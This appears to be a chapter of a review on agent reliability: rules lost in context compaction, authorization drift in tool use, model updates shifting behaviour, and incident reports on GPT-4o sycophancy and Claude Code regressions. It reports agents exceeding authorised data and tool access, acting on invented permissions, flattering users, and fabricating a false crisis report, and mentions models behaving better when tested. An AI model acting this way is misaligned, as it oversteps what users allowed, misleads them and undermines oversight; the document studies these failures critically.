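Measures of task success can miss this kind of loss. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) ran recent models on long programming and research tasks and varied how soon compaction began. The timing made no measurable difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In one benchmark, the agent has to rebuild a program and must not copy the original, base its work on the original or use the internet. On average, the first summary left out about one of these three rules, and about two were missing after the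 tenth.

Salle and colleagues explain that the agent can recover its progress by rereading its files, but the rules exist only in the conversation. In records of real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone roughly six times as often as they dropped descriptions of what to build. The evidence on the three rules comes from only two programming tasks, with two runs for each set-up.

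### Rules added in summaries

A summary can also contain permissions or restrictions that nobody gave. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, looked for these in tasks with a complete record of what the agent was allowed to do. In one case, a manager approved a change and then withdrew the approval, but the agent's summary still included a sentence saying he had approved it. Working from this summary, the agent made the change in two of four runs. When Chu replaced the sentence about the approval with neutral text, the agent never made the change.

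Such errors were uncommon in a set of new test cases. Two small open models invented a restriction in 1.2% and 2.4% of summaries, respectively, and a permission in 0.1% and 1.3%. The true rates may be higher because the LLM judges read only the summaries that a simple program had flagged.

The evidence that these sentences change behaviour is weaker than the evidence on lost rules. Replacing false permissions lowered the number of runs with an unauthorised action from 24 to 7 out of 120, but Chu chose this analysis after seeing the data. A later set showed a smaller fall, from 17 to 11 out of 48. For invented restrictions, the main planned test found no clear effect on how often the agent asked for confirmation.

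Some of the invented restrictions came from a vague prompt that told the agent some actions needed approval. Chu replaced this wording with a sentence saying where such requirements come from. The share of summaries with an invented restriction fell from 1.8% to 0.3% on new tasks, and the agent asked for required approvals about as often as before.

### Keeping rules outside the summary

The most direct remedy for lost rules is to exempt them from compaction. Chen's version, constraint pinning, stores each rule separately and restores it word for word after every compaction, which adds about 47 tokens. With pinning, no model broke a rule in any of the 189 episodes. Pinning didn't make agents too cautious either, since they completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was just part of the full conversation.

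Rules in the system prompt also survived, because many harnesses don't change that part of the context. A shop can put its refund limits there, but this doesn't help with an instruction that a customer or employee gives halfway through a conversation. Keeping the oldest turn of the conversation unchanged also worked in Chen's tests, but only because the rule appeared in that turn.

The harness can protect a rule only after someone or something has recognised it. Wang and colleagues used a small model to read each user message and add any lasting instruction to a list. The list kept between 90% and 95% of the instructions. Adding it to the summaries raised compliance from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. They measured compliance mainly with two-choice questions, so 54% is not much better than guessing.

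The small model reads only what the user writes, so it would miss a rule in a policy document the agent had looked up. A list of instructions also has to drop any that the user withdraws, or it will reproduce the error in Chu's example. If a program can check a rule, as when a payment tool rejects large refunds, enforcing the rule doesn't depend on the context.

### Using more than the task authorised

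An agent can also overstep during a single task as it comes across more data and tools. Suppose a user asks for a follow-up email and supplies the customer's contact details. Those details are enough to write the email, but the agent also looks up the customer's private history and searches a manager's mailbox for background. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, built 648 tasks in which this kind of extra access looks useful but isn't needed.

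They describe what a task authorises as a boundary with four parts, written $B = (D, T, S, H)$. These are the data the agent may read, the tools it may use, the scope of the request, and how long it may continue. Each task comes with a list of tool calls that would cross the boundary. If $d_r$ is 1 when run $r$ contains at least one such call and 0 otherwise, the drift rate over $R$ runs is

$$DR = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} d_r$$

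A run with one unauthorised lookup therefore counts the same as a run with ten. The table shows results for 13 models. The last column gives the share of runs that completed the task and stayed within the boundary.

| Model | Task completed | Drift rate | Completed without drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 92.5% | 60.5% | 37.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 91.7% | 54.7% | 41.8% |
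| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.1% | 46.5% | 49.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 90.3% | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 91.9% | 43.4% | 52.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 70.7% | 38.9% | 42.6% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 82.9% | 32.3% | 54.9% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 81.3% | 25.0% | 62.3% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5% | 23.6% | 62.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62.7% | 16.8% | 53.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.8% | 12.4% | 33.8% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

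Reading too much data was the most common violation for nearly every model. Drift rates also varied by subject area:

| Area | Tasks | Drift rate, all models |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity and workspace | 38 | 49.5% |
| Security | 43 | 41.1% |
| Finance and e-commerce | 36 | 40.3% |
| Personal and lifestyle | 26 | 39.4% |
| IT and cloud | 247 | 34.1% |
| Social and communication | 78 | 32.4% |
| Data and research | 180 | 32.1% |

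Models that completed more tasks generally had higher drift rates, partly because models that do little, such as Llama-4-Maverick, have few chances to overstep. Once Cao and colleagues accounted for model family and subject area, successful runs were no more likely to include a violation than failed ones. Completing a task didn't usually require a violation, since for 86% of the tasks, at least one run succeeded without drift.

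These rates are a poor guide to how often agents cross boundaries in ordinary work, because the tool results contain remarks that make the extra step look useful. An automatic check approved a task only if at least two of eight trial runs crossed the boundary, and people reviewed the tasks that failed this check. One of the two models in those trials was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so its place at the top of the table may partly reflect how the tasks were selected. The boundaries also rest largely on unstated professional norms, and some users might welcome the extra research. A person audited 20 of the tasks and found a flaw in the permitted route in 6 of them.

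The study measures authorization drift by comparing an agent's actions with what the task allowed, not with the agent's earlier behaviour, so despite the name it is not necessarily behavioural drift. Within a run, agents tended to read too much data early and use unauthorised tools late, but this order partly depends on where the designers placed the temptations.

Cao and colleagues also tried a harness that makes the agent plan before it acts. It cut the drift rate of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from 61% to 8%, but the share of drift-free runs that completed the task fell from 94% to 23%. Much of the apparent improvement therefore came from runs in which the agent did not complete the task.

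### Whether drift keeps growing

*Agent Drift* examines how agents decline over long use, based on 847 simulated workflows rather than deployed agents. It reports that drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions, and that drifting systems completed 50.6% of their tasks, compared with 87.3% for stable ones. The simulation imitated GPT-4 and two older Claude models, but the description of the method doesn't give the rule that makes the simulated agents change. The results can show what follows from the simulation's assumptions, but not whether real agents behave that way.

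The median of 73 also depends on the choice of threshold. *Agent Drift* combines 12 measures, such as tool choice and the similarity of answers, into an index where 1 means perfect stability. The paper's method section defines drift as an index below 0.75 for three consecutive measurements, but the median uses 0.85. The index initially fell by 0.08 per 50 interactions. At that rate, an index starting at 0.94, the value for the untreated group in another part of the study, would take about 119 interactions to reach 0.75.

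*Agent Drift* reports that systems with a low index needed about three times as many human interventions. The index itself includes how often people have to intervene, so some of the reported harm is built into the comparison. The paper's estimates that remedies reduce drift by 52% to 82% come from the same simulation.

*Drift No More?* (2025) measured how far language models' replies diverged during conversations, using rewriting tasks and τ-bench, a benchmark with simulated customers. The divergence levelled off, and reminding the models of their goal reduced it.

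A simple calculation shows how both patterns can arise. Suppose each turn adds an amount $a$ to the divergence $d$, and the model corrects a share $b$ of what is already there:

$$d_{t+1} = d_t + a - b\,d_t$$

The divergence then settles at $a/b$. With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.2$, this is 0.5, and a reminder that doubles the correction $b$ to 0.4 lowers it to 0.25. If earlier errors instead cause more errors, $b$ is negative and the divergence keeps growing. *Agent Drift* proposes this kind of feedback.

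Whether behaviour worsens, improves or levels off during long use depends on the agent. Xiong and colleagues found that agents got worse when they stored all their errors and improved when they stored only correct work. *Drift No More?* found that drift levelled off, but it studied conversations, and some of its τ-bench measurements describe the model that played the customer rather than the agent. It therefore doesn't show that an agent with months of accumulated memory will stabilise. Even if an agent does stabilise, its behaviour may not be acceptable, since it could settle into breaking a rule in most of its tasks.

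## What repeated tests and production records show

In the experiments above, researchers caused the changes they measured. But when a company rents a model, the provider can replace it without telling the company. The company can check for changes by asking the same questions again later and comparing the answers. Several research groups have done this with ChatGPT, and the operator of one agent system has published a detailed record of the system's failures in daily use.

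### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

A 2023 comparison is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows why such tests are hard to interpret. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) tested the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight tasks. When the models had to tell prime numbers from composite ones, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

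Half of the 1,000 numbers were prime, so a model that called every number composite would score 50%. The June version of GPT-4 called about 99% of them composite. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, but GPT-4's answers averaged 638 characters in March and 4 in June, so the newer version had mostly stopped writing out the steps. When the prompt didn't ask for reasoning, the two versions' scores differed by 9 points instead of 33.

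One objection to the study is that some of the changes it measured were in format rather than ability. The clearest case is a set of 50 easy programming problems for which the models had to return only code. Between March and June, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran and passed the tests fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had put formatting marks around the code, which made the program invalid. After Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the June version solved 70% of the problems, while the March version still solved 52%. Similarly, GPT-4's compliance with an instruction to answer yes or no in square brackets fell from 99.5% to 0.5%, largely because the June version capitalised the first letter.

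The objection is a good reason not to conclude that GPT-4 had become less capable, but format matters to an agent because the harness has to parse the model's output. A model update can also repair an agent. Chen and colleagues tested one that answers questions by searching Wikipedia, and with GPT-4 its share of exactly correct answers rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June. In one example, the March version found the right answer, but the harness rejected it because the output lacked the expected label.

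Average scores can also hide a large change. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by only 0.8 points between versions, but 27.9% of its answers changed. Some answers would have changed even if the researchers had rerun the same version, and they don't report a repeat run for the exam.

Comparing test scores from only two dates doesn't show how they changed in between. *ChatLog* (2023) ran the same tests on ChatGPT every month. ChatGPT's score on an emotion recognition test was 24.90% in June, 28.88% in July and 25.10% in September, so comparing only June with September would have shown almost no change. The clearest changes came between March and April and between June and July, with little movement in April and May, which suggests abrupt switches to new versions.

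### One model name, two months apart

Chen and colleagues compared dated versions, so they knew that the model had changed. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested "gpt-5-chat-latest". According to OpenAI's documentation, that name points to whichever version of GPT-5 ChatGPT currently uses, so the model behind it can change over time.

The researchers tested how ChatGPT responds to people who show signs of delusional or conspiratorial thinking. Another language model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user in 20-turn conversations, each starting from one of 14 opening messages. Graders marked each reply for four harmful behaviours, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, and four helpful ones, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help. They also rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3.

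In mid-August 2025, the model behind this name showed roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful. In early October, the helpful behaviour far outweighed the harmful. GPT-4o changed little between those dates. This makes it a useful control, because a change in the simulated user or the grading would probably have affected both models.

The size of the reversal is less certain than its direction. Each date has only 14 conversations for each model, and the August results come from an earlier run of a benchmark called SpiralBench. GPT-5 graded all the conversations for this comparison. When two research assistants graded the October conversations, helpful behaviour exceeded harmful behaviour by 5.05 to 1.95, or about 2.6 to 1. The study doesn't report human grades for August or a second run within the same month. It also can't identify the cause, since OpenAI might have changed the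 model, its hidden instructions or its safety filters.

Kirgis and colleagues also compared the API, which lets other software call the model directly, with the ChatGPT website. GPT-4o's harmful-behaviour score was 12.70 through the API and 7.40 on the website, where it suggested outside help about 40 times as often. A shop that tests a model directly, without its own harness, may therefore measure behaviour that its customers never see.

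On the website, GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggested outside help about equally often, but at different points in the conversation. GPT-4o's suggestions peaked at the fourth turn and then declined, while GPT-5's increased towards the end, after the simulated user's delusion had had more time to deepen. A monitor that recorded only the average for each conversation would miss this difference. None of these tests involved tools, so they show that a hosted model's behaviour can shift but not how that would affect an agent's actions.

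### How much an unchanged model differs from itself

Suppose the shop replays 500 old refund claims through a new model version, and the agent makes a different decision on 6% of them. To interpret this figure, the shop needs to run the old version twice on the same claims. If those two runs differ on 5% of the claims, the new version may not have changed much, but if they differ on only 0.5%, it almost certainly has. Running the old version twice is a null test, because the model is the same both times and any difference must be noise.

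Chen and colleagues repeatedly tested the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 on 1,506 opinion-survey questions. The answers to 27% of the questions changed between versions, but two runs of the March version differed on only 2.8% and two runs of the June version on 7.0%. Randomness therefore can't explain most of the change.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) includes the null test in its measuring procedure. A disposition is a stable tendency, such as refusing dangerous requests. One set of questions measures self-interest by testing whether the model turns down resources or access that its task doesn't require. Another measures whether it accepts oversight. Each of these two sets has 30 questions, each worded six ways, and every model answers all 180 versions twice. A third set contains 35 harmful requests. A separate language model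 labels each answer as acceptable or not.

Kaplan ran the null test on 40 combinations of model and settings. On self-interest, two samples from the same combination typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

The noise determines the smallest change that the procedure can reliably detect. Kaplan defines this as the change it would find 80% of the time at the 5% significance level, which equals 2.8 standard errors. This minimum ranged from about 3 to 11 points for self-interest and oversight, depending on the model and settings, and from 11 to 23 points for harmful requests. The procedure could therefore report "no change" for harmful requests even if compliance had risen by ten points.

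Resolution was best for models that nearly always gave the acceptable answer, since their answers varied little. Improving resolution from 3 points to 1 would take roughly 300 basic questions instead of 30. Adding wordings helps less, because a model tends to answer different wordings of the same question alike. A better judge would also help little, because labelling accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability. Most of the rest came from randomness in the tested models.

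Kaplan checked that the procedure could detect real drift by training a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 6,000 medical questions and varying the share of subtly harmful answers. The model can reason before it answers, and an operator can switch this off. The table shows the change in its rate of acceptable answers on self-interest, in percentage points, compared with the same model trained only on correct advice.

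| Share of harmful answers in training | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

With reasoning on, the procedure detected nothing until the harmful share reached 90%, even though the same trained model had changed by 30 points at a share of 75% when reasoning was off. The fall of 4.7 points is too small to confirm with 30 questions. A company that tests its agent with reasoning on, then turns reasoning off to save money, could release a change that its tests could not detect.

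An overall score can also hide drift. In a preliminary run covering seven dispositions, training on harmful advice moved the average by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, while self-interest fell by about 18 points. Kaplan then wrote new questions on self-interest, because picking the disposition with the largest change tends to exaggerate the size of that change. The new estimate of the drop was 12 points.

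The original model almost never reached its token limit before answering. After training on correct medical advice alone, it did so at least once on 30% of the questions. Counting unfinished answers requires no judge and can reveal that a model has changed, although not whether the change is harmful.

Kaplan tested only two small open models, using deliberate changes rather than provider updates, and asked questions in a chat format. The study therefore doesn't establish how well the procedure would work on a closed service like ChatGPT. The procedure might do worse there, because the same unmodified model gave results up to about 3 points apart on different servers, and customers can't choose a provider's servers. Two LLM judges rated the questions 6 out of 7 for resembling a test, so a model that behaves better under testing could evade the procedure.

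### Eight weeks of one agent system

A production record can include failures that a repeated test misses because none of its questions cover them. The system in Wu's record is a personal assistant that has run on a single Mac since March 2026. It sends messages through WhatsApp and Discord, runs about 40 scheduled jobs and uses models from eight providers. It has 4,286 unit tests, which check individual pieces of code, and 827 further checks on its set-up and behaviour.

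Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents of silent failure. That is one every two and a half days. Wu sorts them by how the error escaped notice:

| How the error escaped notice | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirk of the computer or its software | 1 | A text-processing tool crashed on invalid characters and stopped a monitoring script for 7 days |
| Wrong assumption in the code | 4 | A program looked for a file in three wrong places and ran without its filter for 5 days |
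| Error suppressed or stripped of its cause | 5 | A used-up quota reached the operator only as "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" |
| Error turned into believable false output | 4 | A digest reported a crisis that didn't exist |
| Missing operational step or faulty diagnosis | 8 | Backups to an external drive failed for 60 days |

In the incident behind the 13-hour figure, the agent saved a note saying "task complete" in HEARTBEAT.md, which the harness treats as a control file. Any text in that file makes the model answer with a fixed acknowledgement when nothing needs attention, and another program removes this acknowledgement before sending a message. The user therefore received no replies for 13 hours, although every program did what its designers intended. The record also includes a nine-hour outage during which three alarms failed, so 13 hours may not be the minimum.

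The 60-day figure also overstates the detection delay, because the operator knew about the failure for at least part of that time. Wu describes several weeks of work on six wrong explanations and elsewhere calls the episode a 60-day investigation. The Mac's privacy settings were blocking scheduled programs from the backup drive, along with the tools the operator used to investigate. Those tools returned empty results, which the diagnostic program recorded as normal.

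People found about 70% of the silent failures by reading the system's output and noticing, for example, that a digest looked shallow or that the previous day's analysis had never arrived. Unit tests found almost none, but Wu selected only silent failures, and a problem caught by a test would not have become one. Wu labels the shares as qualitative and doesn't give the counts. The main reader had designed the system and knew what its messages should look like, whereas a customer of the refund shop would know less about what to expect.

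### From a malformed character to a false report

Every night, one of the assistant's jobs looks for connections across about 290 saved notes. It uses a model to extract findings from the notes in batches, caches the results, and then uses a model to combine them into a report for the user.

One night, text collected from the web contained a malformed character. The program that prepared the request crashed while writing it, leaving it incomplete. The next program couldn't read the request and returned the error "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON". The job's logging function wrote this error to standard output, where programs normally write their results. The job treated everything written there as findings, so it stored error messages in the cache.

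The second model received these messages with an instruction to find connections between them. It produced a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models). The system sent this analysis to the user as a routine digest and raised no alert.

Wu explains the last step by saying that a model given error codes is most likely to build a story about trouble at a platform. This is plausible, but Wu doesn't report testing it by rerunning the job with different cached text. The earlier steps are easier to establish from code and logs. The most important repair was a very small change that sent diagnostic messages to a separate channel, which kept them out of the findings even if a request failed.

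Two related incidents fit the definition of a combined-source failure. In one, the system gave a model a list of relevant research papers to enrich the evening digest. The model connected them with the user's project and announced the public release of a version that existed only in the project's internal changelog. In the other, a genuine system alert entered the chat history as an ordinary message. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model claimed to be following up on the alert and told the user to change a privacy setting on the Mac.

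In the fourth incident in this class, a model call failed, and a simple backup program, not a model, filled a weekly review with leftover headings and marked the job as successful. So a model wrote the false account in only three of the 22 incidents. Many of the others could have happened in any automated system. The record shows that a language model can turn an error into a believable report, but not that agents usually fail this way.

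### Trigger, amplifier and concealer

Wu divides the causes of each incident into three kinds. The trigger is the event that starts it, the amplifier is the design flaw that lets it spread, and the concealer is whatever keeps people from noticing. In the false report, the trigger was the malformed character and the amplifier was a design that mixed error messages with findings. Nothing checked whether the cached text was a finding, and the fluent digest gave the reader no sign of an error.

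The refund agent's failure can be divided into the same parts. The trigger is a customer with a dollar card. The amplifier is the missing currency labels, which let the agent subtract euros from dollars. The concealer is a dashboard that counts completed refunds but doesn't compare them with what customers were owed.

This distinction affects the choice of repair. The shop could correct only this customer's refund, which would let the error recur with the next dollar card, or it could add currency labels and prevent the whole group of errors. Wu reports that every recurrence followed a repair that dealt only with the trigger. In one case, the operator fixed a script that lacked a line it needed to run. Two days later, an automated editing tool introduced the same fault into eight other scripts. A safety feature then skipped the new code in all eight, so they kept running and nobody saw an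 error.

Wu describes a progression from fixing one fault, to writing down a general rule, to having a program check the whole system for violations of that rule. No problem covered by such a check had recurred by the end of the study. This is encouraging, but the study lasted only eight weeks, and some checks had existed for much less time.

### The audit of 15 incidents

Partway through the study, Wu audited the first 15 incidents. For each one, Wu asked whether the system's existing checks could have caught the problem, why they had missed it, and whether the checks added afterwards would stop it from happening again.

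| Finding | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Existing checks could have fully prevented it | 0 of 15 |
| Existing checks could have given partial warning | 2 of 15 |
| Nobody had thought to check that dimension | 12 of 15 |
| New checks would block at least half of the problem | 13 of 15 |

Wu concludes that such audits are good at stopping known problems from returning but poor at predicting new ones. The zero is weak evidence for this because it was close to guaranteed, since an incident the checks prevented would never have entered the collection. The table doesn't show how many other failures the checks stopped.

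The 12 cases are more informative because they help explain the misses. More of the same tests wouldn't have helped if none of them examined the right aspect of the system. But the count of 12 depends on how broadly someone defines a dimension. Error messages in a file of findings could count as a new problem or as another case of a program accepting unchecked input. Narrower definitions make more failures look impossible to foresee.

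The 13 cases include some that the new checks would only partly block, and Wu doesn't say how many they would block completely. The people who wrote those checks already knew what had gone wrong. They test a check by reintroducing the fault to see whether the check detects it. This testing exposed 67 existing checks that had been running empty programs for months and reporting success every time.

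The record comes from one system with one operator, Wu, who is also the paper's author. Anthropic's model Claude helped build the system and its defences, write the incident reports, prepare the counts and draft the paper. Wu and Claude also classified the incidents, so they were assessing their own work. No independent coders classified the incidents, so it is unclear whether other people would have reached the same judgments. The incident reports and code are public, so others can check the dates and counts, but it is harder to judge whether somebody could have foreseen a failure.

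For these reasons, the percentages are a poor guide to other systems. The individual cases are more useful because each one shows how a failure can get past thousands of passing tests, and other operators can check whether it applies to their own systems.

### The "entropy principle"

Liu (2026) claims in *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* that silent failures are inevitable and that disorder in an agent system grows exponentially unless something outside the agent holds it back. The paper cites more than 40,000 controlled trials and over 100,000 production interactions.

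Liu measures disorder, or entropy, with three scores between 0 and 1. $C$ is how faithfully agents pass on information, $A$ is how accurately they complete tasks, and $K$ is how consistently they remember facts between sessions. Entropy is the weighted average of the shortfalls:

$$S(t) = w_1(1 - C(t)) + w_2(1 - A(t)) + w_3(1 - K(t))$$

The weights add up to 1. The entropy principle states that

$$S(t) = S_0 e^{\alpha t}$$

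where $t$ counts rounds of interaction and $\alpha$ is a positive constant.

The two formulas can't both hold indefinitely, because the first caps $S$ at 1 and the second lets it grow without limit. Liu estimates $\alpha$ at 0.0046, which doubles $S$ about every 150 rounds. A system that started at 0.1 would reach the maximum after about 500 rounds, and the second formula would then give impossible values. At best, it could describe the early part of a curve that later flattens.

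The paper also gives inconsistent values for the constant, with a chart showing 0.040 for unprotected agents, almost nine times the estimate in the text. At 0.040, entropy would double about every 17 rounds and reach nearly 500 million times its starting value after 500 rounds.

A bigger problem is that the reported trials don't show agents changing over time. In one experiment, an agent passed technical information to another, and an average of 87.40% of key points survived over 3,000 trials and 87.36% over 10,000. Liu presents this agreement as support for the findings, but it shows only that the average was stable in large samples. Running more trials doesn't test an agent over a longer period of use. The paper also doesn't tabulate entropy round by round, so readers can't check the exponential fit.

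Another result concerns chains of agents that pass data along:

| Steps in the chain | Consistency of the data |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0% |
| 2 | 87.4% |
| 3 | 74.1% |
| 5 | 51.8% |
| 10 | 23.5% |

Longer chains plausibly lose more information, but the losses slow down rather than accelerating. Consistency falls by about 13 points for each of the first two added steps, and by less than 6 points per step between five and ten steps. The table also compares chains of different lengths, so it doesn't show how one system changes as it ages.

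The tests of simultaneous access partly contradict Liu's premise that more complex systems decay faster. As the number of workers grew, corruption rose when they all wrote to the same data, from 71.9% with two workers to 98.5% with ten, but fell from 34.2% to 7.2% when some read while others wrote. Conflicts over shared data also occur in ordinary software, so these tests provide little evidence about language models.

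There are no experimental results for $K$, memory between sessions. The most relevant figure comes from Liu's own records of more than 200 consecutive sessions, in which agents' compliance with rules fell from 94% in the first ten sessions to 61% in sessions 180 to 200. This would be substantial behavioural drift if the tasks were comparable, but the paper doesn't describe the rules, the tasks or the scoring.

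Liu also argues for the principle from 22 properties of agent systems, such as the ambiguity of language and the loss of detail in summaries. Many of these do cause errors, but they don't guarantee that errors keep accumulating. Liu says the principle applies when "a sufficient subset" of the properties is present, but doesn't specify which subsets are sufficient. One property is that agent systems have no way to remove accumulated errors, which is close to assuming the conclusion.

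In the memory experiments by Xiong and colleagues, agents that stored only correct cases improved with use. Liu could reply that checking each case is the kind of outside control the principle calls for. But if every agent that stays reliable counts as controlled, it is hard to imagine evidence against the principle.

Liu, the sole author, works for a technology company and designed the protocols the paper proposes as the remedy. In the trials, the protocols eliminated data corruption and raised the error recovery rate from 0% to 100%. Unprotected agents with no recovery mechanism would fail every recovery test whether or not disorder grows exponentially. The paper claims that protected systems stay below the failure threshold eight times as long as unprotected ones, but the constants in its chart imply five times. It leaves claims about reliability in production to future work.

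One of Liu's recommendations, that a program outside the agent should guard any irreversible action, has better support from other research. The experiments on compaction showed that agents can lose their rules, which is a reason to put the guard outside the agent.

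## What developers' incident reports show

Kirgis and colleagues could tell that the model behind ChatGPT had changed between August and October 2025, but not what OpenAI had changed. Only the developer knows what it altered in a given week and which tests it ran beforehand. Several companies have published this information after a failure, often with exact dates. These companies have an interest in how readers judge them, so outside accounts are a useful check where they exist.

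### A flattering update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT was a chat assistant rather than an agent, but OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how a harmful change got through a full set of tests.

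OpenAI trains these updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model answers a prompt, several reward signals score the answer, and training makes similar answers more likely if the score is high. The April update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on customers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI initially thought that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

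Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a user shares a weak business plan, and the main signal scores an honest answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one. A new signal prefers the flattering answer by 0.3, but counts only 0.4 times as much, so it takes 0.12 off the honest answer's lead and leaves 0.08. If a second change has the same effect, the lead becomes

$$0.2 - 0.12 - 0.12 = -0.04$$

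and training now favours flattery. A test of either change alone would have found the honest answer still ahead.

OpenAI's explanation is tentative. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on giving too much weight to short-term feedback. In its fuller account, it says only that each change "may have played a part". OpenAI doesn't report removing the changes one at a time, so nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributed.

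Before the launch, OpenAI ran safety tests, automated evaluations of skills such as mathematics and coding, hands-on sessions with experts, and an A/B test in which a small number of users received the new version. None of the evaluations used to decide on the launch tracked sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage sycophancy, staff had discussed the risk for some time, and researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but OpenAI had not made that work part of its release process.

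The A/B test measured ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. This made it a poor check on the new reward signal, because a model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings will tend to do well in a test that counts them. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the good numbers, which it later described as the wrong call.

The release began on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday, about three days later, user feedback and internal signals had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI gives no estimate of how many people the update harmed. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and the company acknowledged that this kind of behaviour raises concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

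OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch, even when the only evidence is qualitative. It also promised to announce subtle updates, along with their known limitations. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected users to notice little difference.

### Three changes to Claude Code

In spring 2026, users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, complained for weeks that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the harness and its settings. The underlying models had not changed, and customers who called them directly through the API were unaffected.

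| Change | In effect | What Anthropic's tests found before release |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Slightly worse results, much faster |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | No problem |
| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | No problem, over several weeks |

Claude Code's effort setting controls how long the model reasons before it acts. At "high", Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. Anthropic therefore made "medium" the default and explained the change in a message inside the product. It had measured the loss of quality and decided that the extra speed was worth it, but it had misjudged what users wanted, and they soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic first made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on the default,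 and after 34 days it changed the default back.

The second change failed silently. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made each edit. Anthropic wanted to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, because resuming a long session is slow and expensive. A bug made the program clear it on every later turn too. The agent continued to edit files and call tools, but with less and less record of its reasons. It repeated itself, forgot things and made odd tool choices.

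This bug got past human and automated code review, unit tests, end-to-end tests and Anthropic's own use of the product. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers, and the other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which happened to suppress the bug in most sessions. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week. Anthropic later ran its automated reviewer on the faulty code, with the relevant code repositories as context. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not.

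The third change came with the release of Opus 4.7, which tends to write a lot. Anthropic added a line to the system prompt limiting the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in its final answer, unless the task needed more. During the investigation, Anthropic ran ablations, which remove one line of the prompt at a time, on a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the word limits.

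Anthropic reports the 3% drop without a margin of error or the number of evaluations it ran, so the drop could be due to chance. Seeing the same drop in two models makes that less likely, but doesn't rule it out. Anthropic also attributes the damage to the length limit "in combination with other prompt changes", so testing the limit alone might have shown a different effect.

Anthropic reset the usage limits of all subscribers on 23 April. It does not say how much work was lost or how many people were affected. The bug probably also used up customers' allowances faster, because each deletion forced the system to reprocess text it would otherwise have read from a cache. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, Fortune reported that some users felt "gaslit" by an early response implying nothing was wrong.

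InfoQ also describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude Code had become more likely to edit before researching the problem. Any trace shows the order of tool calls, so a company could monitor it without judging whether the code is good. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's report doesn't confirm every claim in the audit, although the symptoms match.

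Anthropic promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model every time it changes the system prompt, to release risky changes gradually, and to have more staff use the exact version that customers use.

### Why the complaints looked like noise

Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it could not distinguish the reports from normal variation in user feedback. Each change affected different sessions and began on a different date, so the complaints had no common symptom or starting date. A user on medium effort might complain of shallow answers, and one who returned to a session after a long break might complain of forgetfulness, while a user on high effort who took no long breaks would see nothing wrong.

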